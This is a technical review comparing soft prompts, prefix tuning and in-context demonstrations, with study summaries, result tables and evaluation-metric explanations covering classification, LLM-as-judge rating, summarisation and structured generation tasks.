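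They tested seven models on seven datasets. They trained soft prompts of 10 virtual tokens for 80 steps on about 640 of a benchmark's training items, then compared them with a zero-shot prompt and a three-shot prompt whose demonstrations came from the same training items. The soft prompts scored significantly higher than both.

Unlike the 2021 comparison, this one ran both methods on the same models. The data were still unequal, since the soft prompts used 640 labelled items and the few-shot prompts used three. Three demonstrations is also few compared with GPT-3's prompts, and few-shot scores can shift with the choice and order of examples. A prompt with 30 or 100 demonstrations might have done better, particularly at showing the expected format.

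Erkan's blog post of the same title explains how the team measured knowledge and format separately. Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions on which the model has the right answer, whatever form it takes. On multiple-choice tasks, the program picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. On open questions, a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. Format-following accuracy is the share of responses in the expected form, whether right or wrong. For multiple choice, the text must exactly match one of the listed options, and for open questions Qwen3-32B judges whether the form is correct.

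During training, format-following rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. The models could therefore find the right answer about as often before training as after it. The soft prompt raised the benchmark score by getting them to write their answers in a form the scoring program accepted. Multiple-choice tasks levelled off after about 40 steps, since the model only had to copy out an option with its letter, while open questions took about 80 steps.

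One of Erkan's examples is a word problem about seashells whose answer is 16. The base model works this out correctly but doesn't put "#### 16" on its own line. It then repeats the question and arrives at 8. With a soft prompt, it does the same arithmetic, writes the expected line and stops. Cutting off the base model's output at the repeated question would have removed the wrong answer, but the right one would still have lacked the "####" marker.

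Erkan's team measured knowledge on multiple-choice tasks by scoring the labels, as the program in the news example does to pick a topic, and a short soft prompt left that measure unchanged. Anyone who already classifies this way should expect little from 80 steps of prompt tuning, and Erkan agrees that such scoring works well for fixed choices. The gain from tuning matters more when the model has to write out its answer.

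The flat knowledge score doesn't rule out that soft prompts can improve a model's judgement. Erkan's team deliberately kept training short, choosing 80 steps because the soft prompt had taught the format by then and knowledge had not changed. Lester and colleagues trained for 375 times as many steps. The measure for open questions can also overrate an untrained model, because it counts a response that rambles through several candidate answers as knowledgeable if one of them is correct. This could hide a real improvement.

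Developers often compare several base models before choosing which to train further. Erkan's team tested how well each method predicted the ranking of the finished models by counting the swaps between neighbours needed to turn the base models' ranking into the final one. Soft prompts predicted the order more reliably than either text prompt. With text prompts, including few-shot ones, many base models scored so close to zero that the scores could hardly be used to rank them, and the sorting program put them in alphabetical order.

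### Rating chatbot replies as people do

Rating is harder than simple classification because a model may correctly rank one reply as ruder than another and still score them differently from people. In *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues trained soft prompts to bring a model's ratings closer to people's. Their data came from FairBotBench, a bilingual collection of online-shopping conversations in which people rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

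Janusko and colleagues used four open models: Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each received a short written rubric that described the five scores. In the main condition, which the paper calls hybrid, the models received trained virtual tokens along with the rubric. The researchers also tested the untuned models with a longer annotation guideline, which adds general rules and a procedure to follow. They did not test demonstrations, so their results only compare soft prompts with written instructions. A prompt with a few rated replies might have done better than either the rubric or the guideline.

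They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average squared distance between people's rating of a reply and the model's rating of the same reply. Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would predict.

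The ordinal version, which Janusko and colleagues used, takes account of the order of the scores without assuming equal steps between them. The distance between two scores is the number of ratings in the pool from one score to the other, counting each rating at the two end scores as half. Suppose people rate four replies 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the model gives each a 1. The pool then holds four 1s, one 4 and three 5s. The distance from 1 to 5 is 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, and from 1 to 4 it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Dₒ is (3 × 4.5² + 2.5²) / 4 = 16.75, Dₑ is 10, and alpha is −0.675.

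If the model gave every reply a 5 instead, three of its four ratings would be right, but alpha would be 0 because the model would not have distinguished between the replies. Alpha can also be negative if the model reverses the scale. If people give 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the model gives 5, 4, 2 and 1, alpha is −0.75, even though the model ranks the replies consistently, in exactly the reverse of people's order.

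Agreement was higher with the hybrid prompts than with the short rubric in all twelve combinations of model and quality. The smallest Qwen model gained the most, with agreement rising from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. Across all models, the average error ranged from 0.886 to 2.641 rating points with the short rubric and from 0.348 to 0.824 with the hybrid prompts.

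Starting values as low as −0.76 suggest that a model was misusing the scale. Janusko and colleagues describe the small Qwen model's ratings as collapsed, meaning bunched on a few scores, and they attribute part of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's negative agreement on toxicity to reading the scale backwards. The rubric makes this mistake easy because a 5 for toxicity means "polite, respectful, neutral", but the prompt ends with "Toxicity score:", so the model has to give a courteous reply a high toxicity score. The bias scale is also reversed, with 5 meaning no bias.

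The longer guideline, which describes the scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), improved agreement substantially without any training. The soft prompts still did better, even though they were used with only the short rubric. But they had been trained on replies that people had already rated, while the guideline provided only a description. The lack of a comparison with demonstrations matters because they would also have given a model some of those ratings.

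The hybrid prompts also made some small models competitive with larger commercial ones. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 mini did on all three qualities. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored below both. The OpenAI models used a fixed text prompt and had no training on these ratings, so Qwen's lead is evidence that it fits this group of annotators more closely, not that it has better judgement in general.

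### Controls, seeds and a second dataset

Putting any extra vectors in front of the input might disrupt a model enough to correct a fault such as giving every reply the same score. Janusko and colleagues tested this by putting untrained virtual tokens in the prompt, with ten different sets of starting values. These sometimes improved on the worst baselines, but the results varied widely from set to set. Trained tokens did better in every case except the 1-billion-parameter Llama on bias when training started from random numbers. Most of the gain therefore came from the labelled ratings.

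Across three random training seeds, the standard deviation in the soft prompts' alpha was at most 0.015 for the largest Qwen model, but it reached 0.09 on personalisation for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The Llama models generally did better when training started from the embeddings of real text, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen did slightly better when it started from random numbers. For the main results, Janusko and colleagues used whichever starting point scored higher on the test items, which slightly inflates the soft prompts' scores.

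A further experiment left out the written rubric in both training and testing. Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha rose by 0.042 on bias, 0.082 on personalisation and 0.028 on toxicity. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got worse on all three, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. The soft prompt could therefore replace the rubric for Qwen, but Llama still needed it. Qwen's small gains may not be due to removing the rubric, because in this experiment the program also read the score directly from the probabilities of the permitted numbers.

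The last test used ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements for detecting implicit hate speech, with labels converted to the same scale. Without tuning, three of the four models had a negative alpha. The toxicity prompts trained on shopping conversations improved every model on every measure. Alpha reached 0.619 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.410 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen's ratings were within one point of the label 78.3% of the time.

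Janusko and colleagues argue that this rules out an explanation based only on how often each score occurs in FairBotBench. But the improvement could still come from learning what the scale means. A model that has learned that 5 means harmless will apply this to any dataset with the same labels, and that alone could turn a negative alpha positive. Agreement was also lower on ToxiGen, as one would expect if the scale transferred well and the finer judgements less well.

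### Format and scale as an explanation

Fine-tuning research has run into the same difficulty. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 3.5 scored 0 out of 200 on a test of following procedures. Spot checks found that its reasoning reached the correct answers, but the model didn't consistently end with a line beginning "ANSWER:", which the scoring program looked for on 167 of the 200 tasks. Training that only taught the model to add this line would therefore raise its score and seem to have improved its reasoning.

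The same explanation fits much of the evidence on soft prompts. In the experiments by Erkan's team, format accounts for almost all of the measured change. With Janusko and colleagues' small Qwen model, much of the 1.5 rise in alpha must come from the escape from a collapsed scale. The T5 results are harder to divide between format and judgement. The middle-sized models' zero scores came from illegal labels, and one virtual token was enough for the largest model, which suggests that the prompt mainly told it which task to do. But matching full fine-tuning on difficult questions also takes good judgement, which the model may have already had or partly gained in training.

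An alpha of 0.75 likewise requires more than the right format. A model that gives every reply the same rating can't get much above zero, so the tuned models' ratings must distinguish good replies from bad ones. Janusko and colleagues leave open whether the soft prompt added that ability or brought out one that was already there. If an untuned model reverses the scale, its ratings can be corrected by subtracting each from 6, and the agreement measured again. If the result is close to the tuned model's, the soft prompt did little besides correct the direction of the scale. If an untuned model has collapsed, so that its ratings hardly vary, the probabilities behind them may still rise and fall with the quality of the reply, which a program could check.

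## Which works better for summarisation and other text generation?

Two studies from 2023 tested both methods on the same generation data, and trained prompts usually scored higher than demonstrations. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no prompt held more than four demonstrations. The scores are also harder to interpret than those for classification, because a news item has many good summaries and a program can't check the model's summary against a single correct answer, as it can with a topic label.

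### Scoring by shared words

Most studies compare the output with a reference, which is a version written by a person, and count the words they share. The usual measure for summaries is ROUGE, which *References Matter* (2025) found in 79% of recent summarisation papers at three language-technology conferences. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output) / (n-grams in the reference)

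where an n-gram is a run of n words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Later studies usually combine this share with the share of the output's words that match the reference, and multiply the result by 100.

Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". The table scores three possible outputs against it, of which the first is Lin's.

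| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| officers shot the attacker | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second output reverses the meaning and gets a perfect ROUGE-1. The third is a fair paraphrase and does worst on all three measures.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, starts from the output instead of the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a combination of four precisions and a penalty for short outputs:

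BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the" gets a p₁ of 1/4 against Lin's sentence. If the output has 8 words and the reference has 10, the score is multiplied by e^(−0.25), or 0.78. BLEU scores are usually multiplied by 100.

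In 2002 BLEU scores had correlations of 0.96 or more with people's judgements of translations, though each test covered only a handful of systems. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE works as well for summaries by modern language models. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that their scores correlated weakly or negatively with human judgement on most of its datasets. Patent documents were an exception for ROUGE-1, probably because their exact terminology matters.

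Human summaries also score low on these measures when compared with other human summaries of the same text. In *References Matter*, their average ROUGE-L was between 24.9 and 28.5 out of 100 on three datasets. The paper ranked summarisation systems by ROUGE using one reference per text, then repeated this with different references, and the two rankings often had little in common. A difference of one or two points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one produces better summaries.

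Overlap scores such as ROUGE can also favour soft prompts. A soft prompt trained on many reference summaries can pick up their typical length, phrasing and choice of facts, while a prompt with one demonstration gives the model only one example of that style. The soft prompt may then score higher because its summaries imitate the references more closely, even if readers would find them no better.

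XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, shows how large this problem can be. Its references are the opening sentences that the BBC prints in bold, which were not written as summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), people rated whether the articles supported these references, and the average was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries from an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with no demonstrations averaged 0.97. With five XSum demonstrations in the prompt, the same model fell to 0.77, although its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. Apparently the demonstrations led the model to include unsupported facts, as the references do. Across the systems in the study, ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.27 with these faithfulness ratings.

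### Trained prompts on news and medical articles

Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on XSum in 2021, but did not test demonstrations. They used BART-large, whose encoder reads the article and whose decoder writes the summary, and trained on about 225,000 articles. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05.

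Prefix tuning did relatively better on E2E, a task that turns a small table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. With GPT-2 Medium it scored 69.7 BLEU, compared with 68.2 for fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggest several reasons for the difference, including that XSum articles are 17 times longer than the tables in their three table-to-text datasets. The best prefix length was about 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for tables. Both facts fit the idea that a prefix and a long input compete for attention, but they don't confirm it.

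Li and Liang compared a prefix with a soft prompt on the same restaurant task. When they trained vectors only at the input layer, BLEU fell to 48.1 with one virtual token, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Adding input vectors did not make up for the lack of trained keys and values in the layers above.

Fine-tuning lost its lead when the test articles covered new topics. Li and Liang trained on general news and tested on sports, where the prefix scored 31.51 in ROUGE-L and fine-tuning scored 30.26. When they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on categories such as health and technology, the prefix led by only 31.47 to 31.15. They suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve general knowledge from pretraining, but call the reason an open question. A new topic is also a smaller change than the new language in cross-lingual summarisation.

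Soft prompts performed worse in *PSP* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which studied summarisation with 300 labelled articles. *PSP* calls this a few-shot setting, but it used the 300 examples to train the vectors and put none of them in the prompt. The model was BART-base, which has about 140 million parameters, and the experiment was repeated with five different samples of 300. The table gives average ROUGE-L on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail, a set of longer news articles.

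| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt (100 virtual tokens) | 21.73 | 22.00 |
| Prefix tuning | 26.28 | 25.50 |
| PSP, best version | 25.41 | 25.64 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.21 | 25.15 |

The ordinary soft prompt went only before the encoder's input. In a pilot experiment, the decoder attended mostly to the virtual tokens and very little to the article as it generated the summary. A summary written that way can be fluent and still miss what the article reports.

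PSP, the paper's own method, makes three changes. It puts virtual tokens before the decoder's input as well as the encoder's. It adds a trained vector to the embedding of every word in a sentence, which marks where sentences begin and end without taking up extra positions. It also trains the prompt on artificial summaries before using the 300 real ones. For CNN/DailyMail, the artificial summary is an article's first three sentences, and the rest serves as the article. For XSum, the summary is made of the sentences that share the most words with the rest of the text. PSP trains about 200,000 parameters and roughly matches the other two strong methods. Some of its gain may come from the extra training on artificial summaries and not from the design of the prompt.

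The model's small size may have put soft prompts at a disadvantage here, since Lester and colleagues found that they work much better in large models. The 2026 evidence doesn't settle this, because it also comes from small models. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization*, Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi (2026) trained three sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google tuned to follow instructions, on nearly 120,000 medical articles. With the largest, at 783 million parameters, a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens reached a ROUGE-1 of 37.24, compared with 40.67 for full fine-tuning and 43.52 for LoRA. On the 248-million-parameter model, going from 20 virtual tokens to 80 lowered the score slightly, from 36.39 to 35.94.

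The articles averaged 3,100 words, but the program cut them off after 512 tokens, so the models wrote their summaries from little more than the introduction. The cutoff applied to all three methods, so the ranking may still hold, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well a soft prompt works with a full-length article.

### Prefixes and demonstrations on the same radiology reports

*RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) compared trained prefixes with demonstrations on the same summarisation task, which was to write the impression section of a radiology report from its findings section. The findings describe a scan in detail, and the impression states the main conclusions. The training data contained about 59,000 reports on CT and MRI scans.

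The researchers used five versions of T5-base, each with 223 million parameters: the original T5, Flan-T5, SciFive (trained further on biomedical papers) and two Clinical-T5 models (also trained on hospital records). For each new report, a program retrieved the one, two or four training reports with the most similar findings and put them in the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Instruction only | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | Prefix tuning |
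|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 29.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| SciFive | 4.2 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 28.9 |
| Clinical-T5-Sci | 5.0 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 33.3 |
| Clinical-T5 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 33.8 |

Prefix tuning did best with all five models, usually by a wide margin, but the margin depended heavily on whether the model had already learned to follow prompts. Flan-T5, the only one with instruction training, came within 2.1 points of its prefix-tuned score when given four demonstrations. Its score was still rising steeply, from 19.6 with two demonstrations to 25.0 with four. The original T5 did better with an instruction alone than with any number of demonstrations. For the four models without instruction training, much of the gap probably reflects their inability to use examples, which is no longer typical of language models.

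Van Veen and colleagues also measured factual agreement with F1-RadGraph, which extracts medical terms and the relations between them from both texts and compares the two lists. Flan-T5 scored 21.6 with four demonstrations and 28.0 with the prefix. This 6.4-point gap is three times the gap in ROUGE-L, so the prefix's advantage wasn't only in wording.

The training data for the two Clinical-T5 models came from the same hospital database as the test reports and may have included some of those reports, which could have raised the models' scores. Three radiologists rated a sample of the generated impressions, but all of these came from a model tuned with LoRA, so no expert judged whether the prefix or the demonstrations gave better summaries.

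No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this comparison with current models. The closest recent evidence is *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), which compares demonstrations with LoRA for summarising biomedical papers for the public. Prompts with three demonstrations got higher overall scores than LoRA on the same models and were 8.58 times faster on average. But the demonstrations paired abstracts with summaries, while the LoRA models were trained on full papers, so the source text differed as well as the method.

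This result and that of Shernazarov and colleagues don't together show that demonstrations beat soft prompts. One study found that demonstrations beat LoRA and the other that LoRA beats soft prompts, but they used different models, texts and scores. Earlier work also found that fine-tuning beat demonstrations. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (2023), fine-tuning Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM on 204,000 XSum articles gave a ROUGE-2 score 18 points higher than prompting with one demonstration. Some of that lead must come from learning the BBC's style of opening sentence, which one example can hardly convey.

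### Five generation tasks on small models

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed comparison outside summarisation, testing soft prompts, demonstrations and the two together. In two of their tasks, ToTTo and DART, the model writes a sentence describing data from a table. In Logic2Text, it writes a sentence expressing a logical formula. In Spider, it turns a question into SQL, the language of database queries, and in MTOP it turns a request to a digital assistant into a structured command.

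They used BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters, OPT with 1.3 billion and GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion. The soft prompts had 25 virtual tokens, and each score is the average of three training runs. The table gives the results for BLOOM. ToTTo and DART are scored with BLEU, Spider and MTOP by the percentage of outputs that exactly match the correct answer, and Logic2Text with BLEC.

| Prompt | ToTTo | DART | Spider | MTOP | Logic2Text |
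|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random demonstration | 5.8 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| 1 retrieved demonstration | 35.1 | 23.9 | 3.9 | 18.5 | 70.1 |
| 3 retrieved demonstrations | 41.3 | 29.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 71.0 |
| Soft prompt | 36.3 | 41.2 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 87.6 |
| Soft prompt and 1 retrieved demonstration | 47.1 | 41.4 | 33.2 | 62.6 | 86.4 |

A retrieved demonstration did far better than a random one on every task. Soft prompts did better still, except on ToTTo, where three retrieved demonstrations scored 41.3 and the soft prompt 36.3, although Sun and colleagues describe demonstrations as only competitive there. The MTOP score may have dropped from one demonstration to three because the prompt became too long. MTOP demonstrations average about 700 tokens, so three of them plus the input come to about 2,800, more than the 2,048-token sequences BLOOM was trained on.

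The gap is widest on Spider, where the soft prompt got 35.5% of the queries right, compared with 5.0% for three retrieved demonstrations. The model also mattered a great deal, since the same training gave 14.4% with OPT and 27.0% with GPT-2 XL.

Prompt tuning went through the full training set up to five times, with 7,000 examples for Spider and 120,761 for ToTTo, while the prompts with demonstrations showed the model only one to three examples. Retrieval also needs the full training set, to search for a similar example. In these results, a model of about a billion parameters usually gained more from training a soft prompt on thousands of examples than from looking up a few of them for each input. The results don't show how soft prompts compare with 30 or 100 demonstrations, or what happens when only a few labelled examples exist.

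It is also unclear how the results would change with a larger model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. On analogy questions, GPT-3 gained more from demonstrations than its smaller versions did. But *QA-prompting* (2025) found the reverse for summarisation. Demonstrations almost doubled the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the improvement shrank as models grew. A large model may already write a decent summary from an instruction alone, which leaves less for either method to add.

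### When the demonstration resembles the input

Adding a retrieved demonstration to a soft prompt greatly improved results on ToTTo and MTOP with BLOOM, but made little difference or slightly hurt results on the other three tasks. To find out why, Sun and colleagues sorted the test inputs by their similarity to the retrieved example. The combination beat the soft prompt alone when the two were very similar. It did worse than the soft prompt alone on the DART and MTOP inputs with the least similar examples, evidently because a poor match can mislead the model.

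ToTTo is unusual in that more than 85% of its test inputs have a very similar training example, often from the same Wikipedia page. For example, one test input asks for a sentence about Daniel Henry Chamberlain from a list of governors of South Carolina. The retrieved example comes from the same list, and its output gives Johnson Hagood's number and years in office. The model only has to copy that sentence and replace the name, number and dates. On ToTTo inputs without such a close match, the combination and the soft prompt alone performed about equally. The 47.1 in the table and the 41.3 for three retrieved demonstrations are therefore poor guides to performance on tasks where new inputs don't closely resemble the training examples.

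Adding a demonstration also made training more predictable in most cases. On MTOP, BLOOM scored 25.2 ± 16.4 across three runs with a soft prompt alone and 62.6 ± 0.7 with a demonstration added. As Sun and colleagues raised the number of virtual tokens from 1 to 150, the spread grew for soft prompts alone, while the combination stayed steadier. They conclude that a demonstration consistently reduces variance, but for GPT-2 XL on MTOP, adding one lowered the average score from 41.4 to 19.8 and raised the spread from 5.6 to 14.9.

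A soft prompt trained alongside demonstrations comes to depend on them. When Sun and colleagues removed the demonstration after training, the ToTTo score fell from 47.1 to 16.7 and the DART score from 41.3 to 4.4. Adding a demonstration to soft prompts trained alone did less harm. Their scores rose on ToTTo and MTOP and fell on the other three tasks, but always stayed above those for the demonstration alone.

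The last experiment tested soft prompts on tasks they had not been trained for. Most failed on their own, but many became useful when the prompt also included a demonstration of the new task. With one retrieved demonstration, BLOOM scored 35.1 BLEU on ToTTo, and adding a soft prompt trained on DART raised this to 41.7. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors hold information that applies to other tasks. However, DART and ToTTo are similar, since both ask for a sentence about tabular data. Adding two more retrieved demonstrations instead of the soft prompt raised the score to 41.3 without any training.

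## With a small labelled set, which does better, and what does each cost to run?

When both methods get the same few dozen labelled examples, soft prompts lose most of the lead they had in earlier comparisons, where they trained on thousands. In the most direct test, neither an ordinary soft prompt nor a prompt of demonstrations was clearly better, and the best results came from training that started from the demonstrations. Soft prompts also used to cost much less to run, but servers can now store the computation for a fixed set of demonstrations and reuse it, which removes much of that advantage.

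### Prompt tuning with 32 examples

Gu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *PPT*, compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on the 11-billion-parameter T5, using 32 labelled examples of each task for training and 32 more for choosing settings. On SST-2, where the task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, a soft prompt of 100 virtual tokens averaged 70.5% accuracy over five runs, while fine-tuning averaged 91.4%. The soft prompt's standard deviation was 15.5 points, so some runs did no better than guessing. With the whole training set, the soft prompt reached 96.8% and fine-tuning 96.1%. A good soft prompt for this task therefore exists, but training on 32 examples doesn't reliably find it.

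Adding ordinary words to the prompt raised accuracy to 87.6% when the review was followed by "It was" and a blank for the model to fill with "good" or "bad". Accuracy also depended on the choice of label words, falling to 76.3% when "bad" stood for positive and "good" for negative, and to 60.0% with "dog" and "cat". Starting the soft prompt from the embeddings of real words lowered accuracy on SST-2 to between 57.0% and 58.9%, although Lester and colleagues had found this method useful in smaller models.

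Gu and colleagues blame poor starting values, but slow training may also contribute. With 32 examples, their 50 passes in batches of 16 came to only 100 steps, while Lester and colleagues ran 30,000. On SST-2, each step of prompt tuning took 0.8 seconds and used 72 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.4 seconds and 259 GB for fine-tuning. But prompt tuning needed many more steps, so with full training sets it took longer overall.

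To remedy this, they first train the soft prompt on exercises made from unlabelled web text, then on the real task. In one exercise, the model is given a sentence and picks, from six candidates, the one next to it in the original document. The model stays frozen throughout, and the resulting vectors become the starting values for training on the 32 examples. The table gives accuracy, except for CB, which is scored with F1. In the "multiple choice" column, both the exercises and the real tasks take the form of a question with listed options.

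| Task | Soft prompt | Soft prompt and written words | Pre-trained soft prompt | Pre-trained, multiple choice | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two grades of sentiment) | 70.5 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 91.4 |
| SST-5 (five grades) | 32.3 | 40.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 | 40.6 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 34.7 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.0 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 |
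| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 50.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 86.5 |

The score of 93.5 on SST-2 relied on more than 32 labels, because a small model trained on labelled Yelp reviews had marked the sentiment of the web sentences. The multiple-choice version scored 94.4 without such labels, so the improvement doesn't depend on them.

On the two tasks where Gu and colleagues varied the amount of data, ordinary soft prompts, pre-trained soft prompts and fine-tuning came to perform similarly as the number of examples rose to 256. They did not test demonstrations, so their results show when prompt tuning has too few examples, but not whether the same 32 examples would have helped more as demonstrations in the prompt.

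### Rescaling vectors against GPT-3

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, compared training with demonstrations, using between 20 and 70 examples per task, as Brown and colleagues had for GPT-3. People often cite the paper as evidence for soft prompts, but its best-performing method, T-Few, doesn't use one. In every layer, T-Few multiplies each component of the keys, the values and the feed-forward network's intermediate results by its own trained factor. All factors start at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. Rescaling the keys changes the attention scores, so T-Few can alter relative attention even within one layer, which Petrov and colleagues showed a prefix can't do.

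T-Few averaged 72.4% on nine groups of tasks, compared with 66.6% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with demonstrations. But T-Few used T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had already been trained on many tasks with written prompts, and T0 scored 66.9% with no examples. Training on the examples therefore added 5.5 points. Demonstrations made T0 worse, probably because its earlier training had used prompts without them. The experiment compares two good pairings of model and method, so it does not isolate the effect of the method.

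Liu and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, on the 3-billion-parameter T0, and could not get reasonable accuracy from it. The table gives median accuracy.

| Task | 10 virtual tokens | 100 virtual tokens | Prefix tuning | Rescaling vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 67.0 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 87.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 84.2 | 74.0 | 90.2 | 94.7 |
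| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 52.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 | 78.0 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning) | 51.6 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 (a harder version of RTE with three answers) | 34.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 48.6 |

Guessing gets about 50% on RTE and WiC and 33% on ANLI, so the soft prompts had learned almost nothing on those tasks. Using 100 virtual tokens instead of 10 made all five scores worse. Accuracy on held-out examples varied widely during training, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect an optimisation problem. They had used the same learning rate as Lester and colleagues, 0.3. They had also trained for 1,000 steps, ten times as many as in the 32-example experiments on SST-2, so too few steps can't be the whole explanation.

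### The same model and the same examples

The comparison by Lu and colleagues comes closest to a fair test because each method uses the same frozen model and examples. Their own method, Context Tuning, refines the demonstrations by training them as either a soft prompt or a prefix. The table gives accuracy.

| Method | 26 language tasks (GPT-2) | MMLU (Llama 3.2, 3B) | BIG-Bench Hard (Llama 3, 8B) | ARC (Llama 3.2, 1B) |
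|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.9 | 35.8 | 40.9 | 1.0 |
| Demonstrations | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Soft prompt, 32 virtual tokens | 41.4 | 39.2 | 50.8 | 12.0 |
| Prefix, 32 positions | 42.0 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 9.3 |
| Soft prompt started from demonstrations | 43.2 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Prefix started from demonstrations | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |

MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The first two benchmarks allowed 16 examples per task, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning problems) allowed 10, and ARC (a set of grid puzzles) allowed fewer than four on average. The Llama model used for ARC had first been fine-tuned on 400 other puzzles, because it could solve none of the ARC puzzles without that training.

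Ordinary soft prompts clearly beat demonstrations only with GPT-2, a 2019 model that gained just 0.7 points from 16 examples. They did slightly worse on MMLU and ARC, and their 0.4-point lead on BIG-Bench Hard was well within the variation between runs. As with the radiology reports, which method does better depends largely on how well the model can use examples in its prompt.

Lu and colleagues compared demonstrations with prefixes on BIG-Bench Hard, using five larger models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. On every model, an ordinary prefix scored 5.4 to 14.3 points lower than demonstrations, while a prefix initialized from the demonstrations scored 3.2 to 6.1 points higher. With Qwen3-32B, the ordinary prefix scored 56.4%, demonstrations 63.1%, and the prefix initialized from them 69.1%. They did not test ordinary soft prompts on these models.

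Starting values again made a large difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, an ordinary soft prompt scored 50.8% when it started from the embeddings of real tokens but 34.4% when it started from random numbers, worse than with no examples. The reverse happened with T5 on SST-2, so starting from real tokens is not a safe choice for every model.

Training also needs settings that demonstrations don't, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. An ordinary prefix on BIG-Bench Hard reached 52.7% after 32 passes through its ten examples and fell back to 50.5% after 64, probably because it had begun to memorise them. With so few labelled examples, a developer can't set many aside to find the right stopping point. The refined prefix was less sensitive to the number of passes, scoring 57.9% after 16, 32 and 64.

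### Hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt

A long context window can hold an entire small training set. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of such many-shot prompts in 2024 and found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared many-shot prompts with fine-tuning on the same data, using a version of Llama-2-7B that can read 80,000 tokens and five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Part of this gain must come from showing more of the labels, since ten demonstrations can show at most ten.

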